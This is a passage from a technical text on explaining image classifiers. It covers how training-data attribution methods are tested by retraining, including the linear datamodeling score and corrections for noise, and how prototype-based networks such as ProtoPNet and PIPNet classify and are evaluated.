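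The simplest way to run the tests is now the free Python toolkit introduced in *quanda* (Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues, 2024). It includes the randomization test and both class tests. In their demonstration on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, they merged all cat breeds into one class and all dog breeds into another, which is closer to practice than random groups. They also included an explainer that scores training images at random, a baseline every such comparison should have. But to save time, they ran TRAK on a single network and limited the influence function and TracIn to the last layer. They warn that both shortcuts make the attributions worse, so a low score may reflect the shortcut rather than the method.

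The current quanda documentation includes ready-made versions of all three tests for CIFAR-10 with a small residual network, along with gradient dot product and gradient cosine. It correctly states that users should expect a match in the class tests if the attributions are based on similarity. Users should also check which label they supply, because Bareeva and colleagues describe a pass as a match with the "correct" class, but their example code supplies the label that the network predicted. For our cat, the retrieved image would have to show a cat to pass under their description, but a dog to pass in their code.

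The toolkit's top-k cardinality test, based on the counts by Barshan and colleagues, detects metrics that keep returning the same images. It counts the different training images that appear in the top $k$ across all query images, then divides by the largest possible count, $k$ times the number of query images. With $k = 1$, the influence function scored about 0.23 in their CIFAR-10 experiment and relative influence about 0.83. The test needs no labels or retraining, so it is an easy first check for the large-gradient problem. A high score is only weak evidence of a good metric, though, because picking one of the 50,000 training images at random for each of 10,000 query images would return about 9,060 different images and score 0.91, higher than relative influence.

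## Checking influence estimates by retraining

An influence score predicts how a network's output would change if the network were trained on different data. If TRAK gives one photo of a tan dog a high score for our cat, networks trained without that photo should be less inclined to output "dog" for the cat. The direct way to check this is to train such networks and look at their outputs. Researchers have disagreed about which networks to train, how many to train, and exactly what the scores should predict.

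### Why deleting one image is a poor test

The obvious experiment is to delete one training image, retrain, and compare the change in the output with the estimated influence. Bae and colleagues compared estimates with retraining results for groups ranging from large random sets down to a single data point. For every method they tested on neural networks, the agreement dropped sharply when only one data point was removed.

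In theory, influence estimates should agree best with retraining when few data points are removed, because the linear approximation behind most of these methods is most accurate for small changes. Bae and colleagues found this pattern for the influence function in linear and logistic regressions that they solved exactly, and agreement was high even when they removed a single point. Those models have a single best solution, so retraining always arrives at the same weights. In a deep network, the differences between training runs hide the effect of removing one image. Poor agreement on single deletions is therefore weak evidence against an attribution method.

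Larger groups give a much stronger signal. Suppose that every training image raises or lowers the output for our cat by the same small amount $b$, and that these effects add up. Deleting one image changes the output by $b$. Now train on random halves of the dataset, so that each of the $n$ images is present or absent as if by the toss of a coin. The outputs then vary from half to half with a standard deviation of about

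$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{n}\,b,$$

which is 112$b$ for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. Random halves test the same scores with a signal over a hundred times as strong.

### Are influence functions fragile?

Before researchers settled on random halves, they tried to avoid the noise by training the finished network for some extra steps without the image in question and recording how the query loss changed. Koh and Liang checked their influence function this way. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) used the same check and found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. The accuracy also depended on whether training had penalised large weights, and it varied considerably between test images.

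Juhan Bae, Nathan Ng and others replied in 2022 in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* One of their objections concerns the extra training steps. If the network had not finished training, its loss on our cat might fall from 1.60 to 1.45 during those steps whether or not the tan dog was removed. We would then mistake the effect of further training for the effect of the deletion. A control run with nothing removed would reveal the mistake.

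Bae, Ng and their co-authors argue that influence functions estimate something different from the effect of leave-one-out retraining. An influence function estimates how the finished network's weights would change if one raised the loss on the removed image while keeping the weights, and the outputs for the training images, close to their current values. They named this response the proximal Bregman response function and found that influence functions approximate it well, even for networks where they match retraining badly.

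I think this reply defends the mathematics but not the usual interpretation. Someone who shows a user the tan dog and says the network would have recognised the cat without it is making a claim about retraining, and according to the reply, influence functions are a poor guide to such claims. The score supports the narrower claim that making this network forget the dog, while changing it as little as possible, would lower its confidence in "dog". That may accurately describe the current network, but it does not establish how the network came to make the mistake.

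In *A Bayesian Approach to Analysing Training Data Attribution in Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) treat the influence of a training image as a distribution over training runs, because each run gives a different value. They found that the noise from retraining is often larger than the effect of a single image. Suppose the influence of the tan dog on our cat averages 0.01 over 20 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error of the average is then 0.022, so we can't tell whether the dog helped or hindered. Anyone who shows influential images should therefore compute the scores on several networks and leave out the images whose average is small compared with its standard error.

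### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues introduced the test that most researchers now use, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). On CIFAR-10, they ran it as follows:

1. Draw 100 random halves of the training set, with 25,000 images in each.
2. Train five ResNet-9 networks on each half. ResNet-9 is a small, fast image network, and the five runs differ only in their seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the images.
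3. Average the five outputs for a query image. The output is the log-odds of the correct class.
4. For each half, add up the attribution scores of the images it contains. The sum is the method's prediction for that half.
5. Compute the rank correlation between the 100 predictions and the 100 average outputs.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 2,000 query images and average the correlations.

For example, suppose an attribution method ranks four subsets, each containing half the training data, 1, 2, 3 and 4 by predicted output, and the outputs of the retrained networks rank them 2, 1, 3 and 4.

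| Random half | Predicted rank | Actual rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |

With $m$ halves and rank differences $d_j$, the rank correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times 15} = 0.8.$$

The test requires training 500 networks, which takes about two and a half hours on one graphics processor at the 17 seconds per network that Ilyas and colleagues achieved. The same networks can be reused to test every attribution method on every query image.

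The LDS uses only ranks, so it does not measure whether a method predicts the right amount of change. A good LDS is therefore not enough to support a claim about how much an image contributed. Ilyas and Engstrom found that the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were of the wrong order of magnitude, and had to rescale them to plot them beside the true losses.

The choice of output also matters for an image like our cat. The test uses the log-odds of the correct class, so it checks the scores for "cat" but not the scores for "dog", which would explain the mistake. One set of scores need not be the opposite of the other, because a training image can shift probability from "cat" to "deer".

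### Datamodels

If the aim is to predict the outputs of retrained networks from a sum of scores, we can skip the gradients and fit the scores to retrained networks directly. The datamodels of Ilyas and colleagues work this way, and Park and colleagues built the LDS on the same framework. For one query image, let $f_j$ be the output of the network trained on random subset $S_j$, for $M$ subsets in all. The datamodel is the list of scores $\beta$, one per training image, that minimises

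$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big(\sum_{i \in S_j}\beta_i - f_j\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\beta_i|.$$

The first part is the average squared error of the predictions. The second part penalises large scores and pushes most scores to exactly zero. Without this penalty, the fit would adjust the 50,000 scores to match random variation between training runs.

Park and colleagues describe datamodels as a kind of oracle for the LDS, because the method fits its scores to the same sort of data that the test uses. But accurate scores may require training tens or hundreds of thousands of networks. Few people can train that many, so datamodels serve mainly as a standard for judging methods that need less computation. Park and colleagues report that TRAK's scores correlate with those from datamodels, while scores from the other methods they compared do not. TRAK has a slight advantage in this comparison,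 though, because it sets scores to zero below a threshold chosen to maximise the LDS on its own trained networks.

A simpler estimate from retraining compares the average output of networks trained with an image to the average of those trained without it. Bae and colleagues tried this on Fashion-MNIST with 512 networks and got an LDS of only 0.11. The square-root formula suggests that chance error was too large. With about 6,000 training images, the outputs vary by roughly 39$b$ between halves. Averaging 256 networks with the image and 256 without it still leaves a chance error of about 3.4$b$, over three times the effect being measured, even before counting the differences between seeds.

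### Published scores on CIFAR-10

The published results for CIFAR-10 do not form a single league table. The studies remove different amounts of data and predict different outputs, and they disagree about whether the target is the average over training runs or one particular run. Ilyas and Engstrom make the last distinction precise by splitting the expected error of a prediction $\hat f$ into two parts:

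$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f).$$

Here $f$ is the output of a network retrained on a subset of the training images, and it varies with the random seed. A better attribution method can shrink the first part but not the second, because the training images do not determine the seed. The second part is zero when the target is a single run with a fixed seed, as it is for MAGIC, so a perfect method could score 1.

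*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) retests MAGIC on ten ResNet-9 networks with different seeds and reports the average result. The table describes the main results of the 2023 and 2024 studies in words because those studies present them as charts.

| Year | Method | Images left out | Target | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | TracIn | Half | Average of 5 runs | Well below TRAK |
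| 2023 | TRAK, average of several networks | Half | Average of 5 runs | About level with datamodels |
| 2024 | TracIn, TRAK and EK-FAC, one network each | Half | Average of 20 runs | Below SOURCE |
| 2024 | SOURCE, one network | Half | Average of 20 runs | Highest |
| 2024 | SOURCE, average of ten networks | Half | Average of 20 runs | Not the highest |
| 2025 | TRAK and EK-FAC | 1% | One fixed run | About 0.25 |
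| 2025 | MAGIC, one network | 1% | One fixed run | 0.96 |
| 2026 | MAGIC, one network at a time | 1% | One fixed run | 0.91 |
| 2026 | MAGIC, one network at a time | 5% | One fixed run | 0.78 |

The 2023 results come from Park and colleagues, and the 2024 results from Bae and colleagues. Within each study, one can compare methods that average the same number of networks. One can also compare the 2025 results with each other, as predictions of how a deletion would have changed one particular network. But TRAK is designed to estimate the average effect over training runs, and the effect on a single run may differ from that average. Even a perfect estimate of the average could therefore score well below 1 on a single run, so the 0.25 does not show how well TRAK estimates the average.

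MAGIC's 0.96 isn't comparable to a score from random halves either, because Ilyas and Engstrom predict the loss instead of the log-odds and remove 500 images where the other studies remove 25,000. MAGIC's score falls as more images are removed, from 0.91 at 1% to 0.78 at 5%. The two results for 1%, 0.96 and 0.91, come from the same method and type of network, so I would not read much into differences of 0.05 between papers.

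Ilyas and Engstrom point out that a perfect method for single runs could also predict the average result across runs, since one could average its predictions over many seeds. A method that perfectly predicts the average would not necessarily predict the result of a single run.

The best source for numbers under one protocol is the experiment by Bae and colleagues on Fashion-MNIST. They trained a small network on about a tenth of the dataset and tested the methods on random halves.

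| Method | LDS with one network | LDS with ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of last embeddings | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The first row is more evidence that similar examples need not be influential. As the TRAK row shows, most of that method's accuracy here comes from averaging over several trained networks, so anyone with only one can expect less accurate estimates.

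The ranking of the methods also depends on how the model was trained. When Bae and colleagues gave 30% of the Fashion-MNIST images random labels and stopped training after three passes through the data, TracIn did better than EK-FAC, which assumes that training has reached a minimum, though SOURCE still came first. The experiments with AdamW showed that the choice of optimiser can matter as much, so a method's score under one training recipe is only a rough guide to its score under another.

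### How training noise lowers the score

On CIFAR-10, training five networks per half leaves a lot of noise in the supposed ground truth. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured this noise in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. They followed the training set-up of Park and colleagues but drew 300 random halves and trained 40 networks on each, 12,000 in all.

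With so many networks, they could separate two sources of variance in the outputs. Let $\sigma_F^2$ be the variance due to which half of the images a network was trained on, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance between networks trained on the same half with different seeds. Attribution methods are meant to predict the first, and the second is noise. The noise-to-signal ratio $\lambda = \sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_F^2$ had a median of 3.43 across the query images, so for a typical image, noise accounts for about 77% of the variance in a single network's output.

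Averaging $R$ networks per half divides the noise variance by $R$. If $\rho$ is the correlation that a method would achieve against noise-free outputs, the correlation we observe is

$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

This formula is for the Pearson correlation, which uses the values themselves instead of their ranks. With $\lambda = 3.43$, it gives the following results.

| Networks per half | A perfect method scores | A method with a true correlation of 0.5 scores |
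|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.238 |
| 5 | 0.770 | 0.385 |
| 20 | 0.924 | 0.462 |
| 40 | 0.960 | 0.480 |

Using rank correlations instead of Pearson correlations makes little difference here. If predictions and outputs follow a joint normal distribution, a Pearson correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.483. Vary and colleagues found that the two never differed by more than about 0.02 in their tests.

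Earlier scores for random halves of CIFAR-10 are therefore too low, and part of their distance from 1 comes from noise rather than from the attribution methods. Comparisons within one study should mostly hold, because the noise lowers every method's score by a similar factor, but comparisons between studies are less reliable. In the table above, the score of a method with a true correlation of 0.5 rises by 20% when the number of networks per half goes from five to twenty, which is the difference between the protocols of Park and colleagues and Bae and colleagues. Dividing old scores by 0.77 would not reliably correct them, because the ratio varies from image to image and probably with the training recipe. MAGIC's scores need no such correction, because they come from runs with fixed seeds.

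The correction requires at least two networks per half. Two networks trained on the same half differ only by chance, so half of the squared difference between their outputs estimates the noise variance. Vary and colleagues average this estimate over all the halves, subtract the noise variance that remains in the averaged outputs, and recompute the correlation. For the same median image, with the signal variance set to 1, the noise variance is 3.43. With two networks per half, the averaged outputs have a variance of $1 + 3.43/2 = 2.715$, and a true correlation of 0.5 appears as $0.5/\sqrt{2.715} = 0.303$. Subtracting the remaining noise variance of 1.715 brings the estimate back to 0.5.

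On CIFAR-10, this correction with two seeds left less bias than plain averaging over twenty. Some researchers will still want the old five-seed score to compare a new method with published ones. Vary and colleagues reconstruct it by correcting for the noise from two seeds and then adding back the noise that five seeds would leave. Across CIFAR-10 and two language tasks, this took two to five times fewer retrainings than training five networks per half.

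They also correct a smaller bias. The ordinary rank correlation is too close to zero on average when it is computed from few halves. For a true value of 0.4, the shortfall is about 0.08 with four halves but less than 0.004 with a hundred, so it hardly affects the standard protocol. The correction is useful for people who can't use a hundred. In one CIFAR-10 test, 32 halves with the correction were as accurate as 96 without it. But the corrected correlation is only meaningful when averaged over many query images. In the worked example with four halves, the correction turns the 0.8 into a perfect 1, although the method put two of the halves in the wrong order.

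The noise ratio also shows how impractical it is to measure the effect of deleting a single image. If the noise variance is 3.43 times the signal variance and the signal has a standard deviation of 112$b$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 207$b$. Averaging divides this by the square root of the number of runs, so it takes roughly 43,000 networks to reduce the chance error to the effect of one typical image. This assumes that effects add up and that networks trained on the full dataset are as noisy as those trained on halves. Some images matter far more than the typical one and would need fewer runs, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

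Attribution scores are also noisy, because they depend on which network is used to compute them. The same kind of formula describes the benefit of averaging the scores over $E$ networks, with $\lambda/R$ replaced by $c/E$, where $c$ is the noise-to-signal ratio of the attribution method. Vary and colleagues could usually predict the score of a large ensemble from two members. A rough application of the formula to the Fashion-MNIST results implies that EK-FAC, which rose from 0.30 to 0.45, would level off at about 0.48, and SOURCE at about 0.54. Much of SOURCE's lead with one network thus comes from less noisy scores, and EK-FAC can close most of the gap by averaging.

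### What a high score leaves open

The LDS checks the sum of 25,000 scores, but a user sees perhaps ten images. A method can do well on the sum and badly on the ten. Suppose that ten training images each raise the output for our cat by 5 units, while every other image raises or lowers it by 1 unit. Consider two attribution methods:

- Method A gives the ten important images a score of zero and gets all 49,990 others exactly right.
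- Method B gets the ten important images right and assigns +1 or −1 to the others by tossing a coin.

The ten images contribute $10 \times 5^2 = 250$ to the sum of squared effects, and the others contribute 49,990. Method A's predictions therefore have a correlation of $\sqrt{49{,}990/50{,}240} = 0.998$ with the noise-free outputs, although the method shows the user none of the ten images that matter most. Method B shows all ten, but its correlation is close to zero.

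This worry matters less when influence is concentrated in a few training images. If the ten images each had an effect of 100 units, missing them would cut Method A's correlation to 0.58, and the test would reveal the problem. Ilyas and colleagues found that datamodel scores are often sparse, with each test image depending on only a few training images. That is reassuring, but the penalty used to fit datamodels is designed to push scores to zero, so the true pattern may be less sparse than the fitted one.

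Random halves also leave large groups of similar images untested. A random half almost always contains between 120 and 180 of the 300 nearly identical photographs of the tan dog, so any network trained on it will still learn that dog. The LDS therefore can't show what would happen if all 300 were missing, which may be what someone investigating the mistake wants to know. The networks in the test also learn from half as many images as the network being explained. Bae and colleagues found that the ranking of the methods usually stays the same when they train on larger or smaller shares of the data, so this difference matters more for interpreting a score than for choosing a method.

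Finally, the reported figure is an average over 2,000 query images. A user usually asks about one image, and a method that averages 0.5 may do much better on some images and no better than chance on others.

### Removing the top-ranked images

The remove-and-retrain test removes the training images with the highest influence scores, which are the ones a user would see. Bae and colleagues trained five networks on the full dataset and chose 100 test images that all five classified correctly. For each test image, they removed the highest-scoring training images, retrained with three different seeds, and checked whether the networks misclassified the test image on average. They repeated this for up to six group sizes, starting with the smallest, and reported the share of test images whose predicted label had changed. For comparison, they also removed random training images from the test image's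 class.

SOURCE did best on this test, even on CIFAR-10, where it had not come first on the LDS with ten networks. The two tests can favour different methods on the same dataset. I would give more weight to removing and retraining when the goal is to show influential images, because that test depends on the top of the ranking.

Testing an attribution method by retraining requires training up to 1,800 networks, and those networks can't be reused to test a new method. The test records only whether the predicted label changes for each test image, so it misses a removal that lowers the network's certainty from 99% to 51% without changing the label. It also measures the effect of the removed images only as a group. If removing forty images changes the label, five of them may account for the whole change, and a user who sees the other thirty-five will learn little.

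Bae and colleagues used only images that the networks classified correctly, but one can adapt the test to a mistake like the one on our cat. One would compute the scores for the label "dog", remove the ten images with the highest scores, and train perhaps twenty networks on the rest. For comparison, one would also need twenty networks trained on all the images and twenty trained without ten randomly chosen images of dogs. If the average log-odds of "dog" is clearly lower in the first group than in both comparison groups, the ten images contributed to the mistake as a group. If about half of the networks trained on all the images classify the cat correctly, the original label was largely a matter of chance, and no set of training images will fully explain it.

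## Choosing prototypes and building networks that classify by them

Prototypes represent a whole class, unlike similar and influential examples. Some researchers choose a few real photographs to summarise the class, which requires no network. Others build a new kind of network that classifies every image by comparing it with prototypes, so the explanation is part of the computation.

### Picking images to summarise a class

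The five most typical of CIFAR-10's 5,000 training cats may be nearly identical, and showing a reader only those five will leave out every unusual cat. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, proposed MMD-critic, which deals with both problems. It selects prototypes that together resemble the class as a whole, and then criticisms, which are images that the prototypes represent badly.

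The name refers to the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic for judging whether two samples come from different distributions. Gretton (2019) illustrates that problem with real handwritten digits and computer-generated ones. Here the two samples are the $n$ images of the class and the $m$ prototypes. Let $k(x,y)$ be the similarity of two images, from 1 for identical images down to nearly 0 for very different ones. Then

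$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{m} k(p_i,p_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x_i,p_j).$$

In words, we add the average similarity within the class to the average similarity among the prototypes and subtract twice the average similarity between the two. The first term stays the same whichever prototypes we choose, so making the discrepancy small means making this score large:

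$$J(P) = \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x_i,p_j) - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{m} k(p_i,p_j).$$

The first part rewards prototypes that resemble many images, and the second penalises prototypes that resemble each other. There are about 26 quadrillion ways to choose five cat images from 5,000, so MMD-critic works greedily, adding whichever image raises $J$ the most at each step.

Suppose the class has only six cats. A, B and C are white cats on sofas, D and E are black cats outdoors, and F is a tan cat on grass. The similarities are invented.

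| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.42 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| F | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.27 |

The score of a single prototype is twice its average minus 1, so A comes first with 0.03. B and C have the next highest averages, but they are so similar to A that adding either one raises the score to only 0.10. Adding D gives the highest score, 0.33, and reduces the squared discrepancy from 0.39 to 0.09.

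To find criticisms, the method computes for each remaining image

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x,x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x,p_j),$$

and looks for values far from zero in either direction. A positive value means that the prototypes under-represent images like $x$. With A and D as prototypes, $w$ is −0.02 for B and C, −0.05 for E and 0.12 for F, so the tan cat on grass is the first criticism. When it selects several criticisms, the method also favours ones that differ from each other.

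A criticism need not be an outlier or an error. F is a criticism when we ask for two prototypes, but if we ask for three, the greedy rule adds F as the third, narrowly ahead of B and C.

The usual similarity is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y) = e^{-\gamma\|x-y\|^2}$, and the user has to set $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is very large, every image resembles only itself, and any set of $m$ images gets the same score, $2/n - 1/m$. If $\gamma$ is close to zero, all images count as identical, and every set again gets the same score. Anyone who presents prototypes should therefore check that the same ones are chosen after a moderate change in $\gamma$.

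According to the documentation of Xplique, a Python library from the research group DEEL, the greedy rule is guaranteed to choose a set whose score is at least $1 - e^{-1}$, or about 63%, of the best possible. The guarantee requires that a new prototype adds less when the set is already larger. DEEL says that the Gaussian kernel satisfies this condition, but whether it does depends on $\gamma$. A Gaussian kernel can produce the table above, where D scores −0.17 by itself but adds 0.30 once A is in the set. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, although the greedy rule happens to find the best pair.

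### What the chosen images describe

If $k$ compares pixels, the prototypes describe only the photographs. They can describe a network only if $k$ is computed from the network's embeddings, as DEEL's example code does with the last convolutional layer. This can change which images are chosen. If a network separates images mainly by background, F may lie close to D because both cats are outdoors, and F would stand out much less as a criticism.

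Even prototypes chosen from embeddings show how the network arranges a class, not how it reached a label. They can still suggest where to look for mistakes. Poché and colleagues describe running the classifier on the prototypes and criticisms to find its weaknesses. If it labels A and D correctly but labels F a dog, that error may help an engineer work out why it misclassified our cat.

Kim and colleagues tested their prototypes by giving each new image the label of its nearest prototype, and reported results competitive with other selection methods. This is a reasonable test of how well the prototypes cover the data, but it provides no evidence about any other classifier.

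If we run MMD-critic on the cats alone, it also takes no account of the dogs, so a cat it picks as typical may look a lot like a dog. ProtoSelect, an alternative that Poché and colleagues describe, draws a ball of fixed radius around each candidate image. It looks for a small number of balls that cover most of the class and few images from other classes. For a reader who wants to know what separates cats from dogs, this is more useful than a summary of cats.

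### How ProtoPNet classifies an image

Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That* (2019). The network compares parts of an image with learned prototypes and decides the label from those comparisons alone. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller describe the computation and test ProtoPNet alongside two successors.

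The first stage is an ordinary convolutional network without its final layer. In the version that Schlinge and colleagues tested, it turns a photograph into a feature map, a 7 by 7 grid in which every cell holds a list of 128 numbers. Each cell roughly corresponds to a patch of the photograph. A prototype $p_j$ is also a list of 128 numbers, and each class has its own, ten per class in their bird experiments. The network measures the squared distance from every cell $z$ to every prototype and keeps the best match:

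$$s_j = \max_{z}\; \log\frac{\|z-p_j\|^2 + 1}{\|z-p_j\|^2 + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that keeps the result finite when the distance is zero. The score of a class is a weighted sum of these similarities. Before fine-tuning, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the others.

Here is an invented example for our cat, with two prototypes per class and $\epsilon = 0.0001$.

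| Prototype | Squared distance to nearest cell | Similarity | Weight for "dog" | Weight for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's drooping ear | 0.1 | 2.40 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Dog's muzzle | 0.5 | 1.10 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Cat's pricked ear | 1.0 | 0.69 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Cat's whiskers | 0.5 | 1.10 | −0.5 | 1 |

The totals are about 2.6 for "dog" and 0.04 for "cat", so the network outputs "dog". The explanation would show the cat's flattened ear next to a dog's drooping ear. To check how much that match mattered, we can set its similarity to zero. The totals become 0.2 for "dog" and 1.2 for "cat", and the label changes to "cat".

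Training adds two terms to the usual loss. One pulls at least one cell of each image towards a prototype of the correct class, and the other pushes the cells away from prototypes of other classes. The resulting prototypes are only lists of numbers, so Chen and colleagues replace each one with the nearest cell from a training image of its class, a step they call projection. Each prototype then corresponds to part of a real photograph. Finally, they retrain the last layer with a penalty on large weights, so that the score for a class depends mostly on what an image resembles and less on what it doesn't.

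### When a match makes no sense to a person

ProtoPNet's label does depend on the similarities it reports. But an ordinary deep network computes the feature map, and the training loss only rewards cells in that map for having similar feature values, whether or not the two patches look alike. If the patches share something that people overlook, the reader will see two ears and draw the wrong conclusion about what matched.

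Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues made this objection in 2021, in *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, and supported it with two experiments on ProtoPNet. In one they added noise designed to mislead the network, and in the other they used JPEG compression artefacts. Either could make the network produce matches that make no sense to a person.

Carefully designed noise fools almost any deep network, but prototype networks, unlike ordinary ones, are supposed to give reasons that a person can verify by eye. The problem also arises with JPEG compression, which isn't an attack. If most of the dog photographs in a training set came from a website that compresses heavily, a "muzzle" prototype might respond to compression blocks, and a person couldn't tell this from the pictures in the explanation. Hoffmann and colleagues warned against taking the matches at face value, but they did not reject prototype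 networks.

The region highlighted as a match, such as an ear, may also not be the region that produced the score. The original ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph and highlights the peak. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, this treats each cell as a square of 32 by 32 pixels. However, the layers of a deep network mix information from across the image, so the numbers in one cell can depend on pixels far outside that square.

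Sacha and colleagues devised a test for this in 2023. They alter the pixels around the highlighted region, but not the region itself, and measure the relative change in similarity, $|s - s'|/s$. If the similarity to the drooping ear fell from 2.40 to 1.20, the change would be 50%, and an explanation that highlighted only the ear would be badly incomplete. Also in 2023, Xu-Darme and colleagues criticised how ProtoPNet draws its patches and recommended other ways of locating them.

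### The proposed repairs

Several of the repairs improve what the reader sees without changing the network. One method traces the similarity score back through the layers to the pixels, instead of enlarging the map. Another shows several training patches for each prototype, which makes it easier to guess what they have in common. Nauta and colleagues, in work that Poché and colleagues describe, alter the hue or shape of the image and record how much the similarity changes. If changing the hue of our cat's ear halves its similarity to the dog's ear, colour contributed to the match. These repairs show what the network compares, but they don't make the comparison more sensible.

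Chen and colleagues suggested pruning prototypes that seem to respond to the background. ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes, so it needs far fewer. It also subtracts a prototype's average similarity across the image from its maximum similarity, which favours prototypes that match one place strongly over those that match the whole image weakly.

PIPNet goes further and has no prototype vectors. It treats each channel of the feature map as a prototype and makes the channels compete for every cell, so that each cell mostly belongs to one prototype. It is trained to assign two altered versions of the same patch, with different colours for example, to the same prototype. This training is meant to answer the objection about noise and compression. PIPNet also allows only positive weights, so a prototype can never count against a class.

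Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, a pruned ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIPNet on four datasets, using 22 measures, 13 of them new. Two datasets require fine distinctions, one among 200 bird species (CUB-200-2011) and the other among 196 car models. The third, NICO, contains ten kinds of animal, and the researchers split it so that the backgrounds differed between training and testing. On the fourth, the networks predicted visible attributes of animals, such as stripes. All the networks started from the same pre-trained ResNet-50, and the results are averages over four runs. A prototype counts as active if its similarity exceeds a tenth of the highest similarity for that image.

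| Network | Accuracy, birds | Accuracy, cars | Accuracy, NICO | Prototypes in use, birds | Active per bird photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 82.6% | 90.0% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPNet, pruned | 69.1% | 81.8% | 90.2% | 1,892 | 1,262 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 83.3% | 89.9% | 205 | 168 |
| PIPNet | 74.0% | 85.8% | 91.4% | 858 | 68 |

Most of the 1,348 active prototypes don't affect the score of any given class. Schlinge and colleagues report that 99.3% of ProtoPNet's final weights on birds were practically zero. With 2,000 prototypes and 200 species, that leaves about 2,800 weights, or 14 per species. A complete explanation of one species' score would therefore need about 14 comparisons, some of them with negative weights, but readers are usually shown only two or three.

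Pruning removed only about 5% of the bird prototypes, and the rest covered the background about as much as before. Schlinge and colleagues take the drop in accuracy after pruning as a sign that background prototypes had contributed to the labels, but the drop on birds is smaller than the variation between runs.

PIPNet had the highest accuracy on all four datasets. It was also the least affected when Schlinge and colleagues changed the brightness and colour of the images, blurred them slightly and added noise and JPEG compression, all at once. This suggests that the problem Hoffmann and colleagues raised has at least a partial remedy, though the test resembles part of PIPNet's training. PIPNet wasn't the simplest network on every dataset, since on NICO it activated 71 prototypes per image, against 16 for ProtoPNet and 3 for ProtoPool.

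None of the networks reliably learned prototypes that each represent a single part. The bird dataset records where the beak, wings and other parts are, and every network's prototypes tended to land on several different parts across the test images. A prototype that seems to represent the beak in one photograph may land on a wing in the next. Schlinge and colleagues ran the test with altered surroundings only on birds, and its results were also mixed, even with the method that traces scores back to pixels. The highlighted regions were most accurate for PIPNet and least reliable for ProtoPool.

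Schlinge and colleagues halved the length of the prototype vectors and gave PIPNet a 7 by 7 grid instead of the original 28 by 28. The networks' accuracies on birds and cars were about 5 to 10% lower than originally reported. The results are good evidence that these networks don't automatically have the promised properties, but weaker evidence about what careful tuning could achieve.

### Fixing the prototypes in advance

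*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) removes most of the complicated training. In ProtoPNet, the prototypes and features change together, so each must keep adjusting to the other. OPAL assigns five channels to each class before training starts and never changes the assignment. At each cell, the channel values sum to 1, as in PIPNet, so one can rise only if others fall. The network records each channel's highest value in the image, $s_k$, scales the resulting vector to length 1, and compares it with a fixed anchor for each class. Each anchor has equal values in its class's five channels and zeros elsewhere.

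The geometry sounds elaborate, but the decision rule is simple. Because all the lists have length 1, the nearest anchor is the one with the highest cosine similarity, which for class $c$ with channels $B_c$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{5}\,\|s\|}\sum_{k \in B_c} s_k.$$

The factor in front of the sum is the same for every class, so OPAL outputs the class whose five channels have the largest total. A reader can check this by adding up the five channel values for each class and comparing the totals.

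OPAL's prototypes are further from actual examples than ProtoPNet's, because they are directions fixed in advance and Carretero and colleagues use no projection step that ties them to training patches. The patches shown from other images are places where the same channel peaked. These patches illustrate what the channel responds to, but the network never compares the query image with them, so "this looks like that" no longer literally describes the computation.

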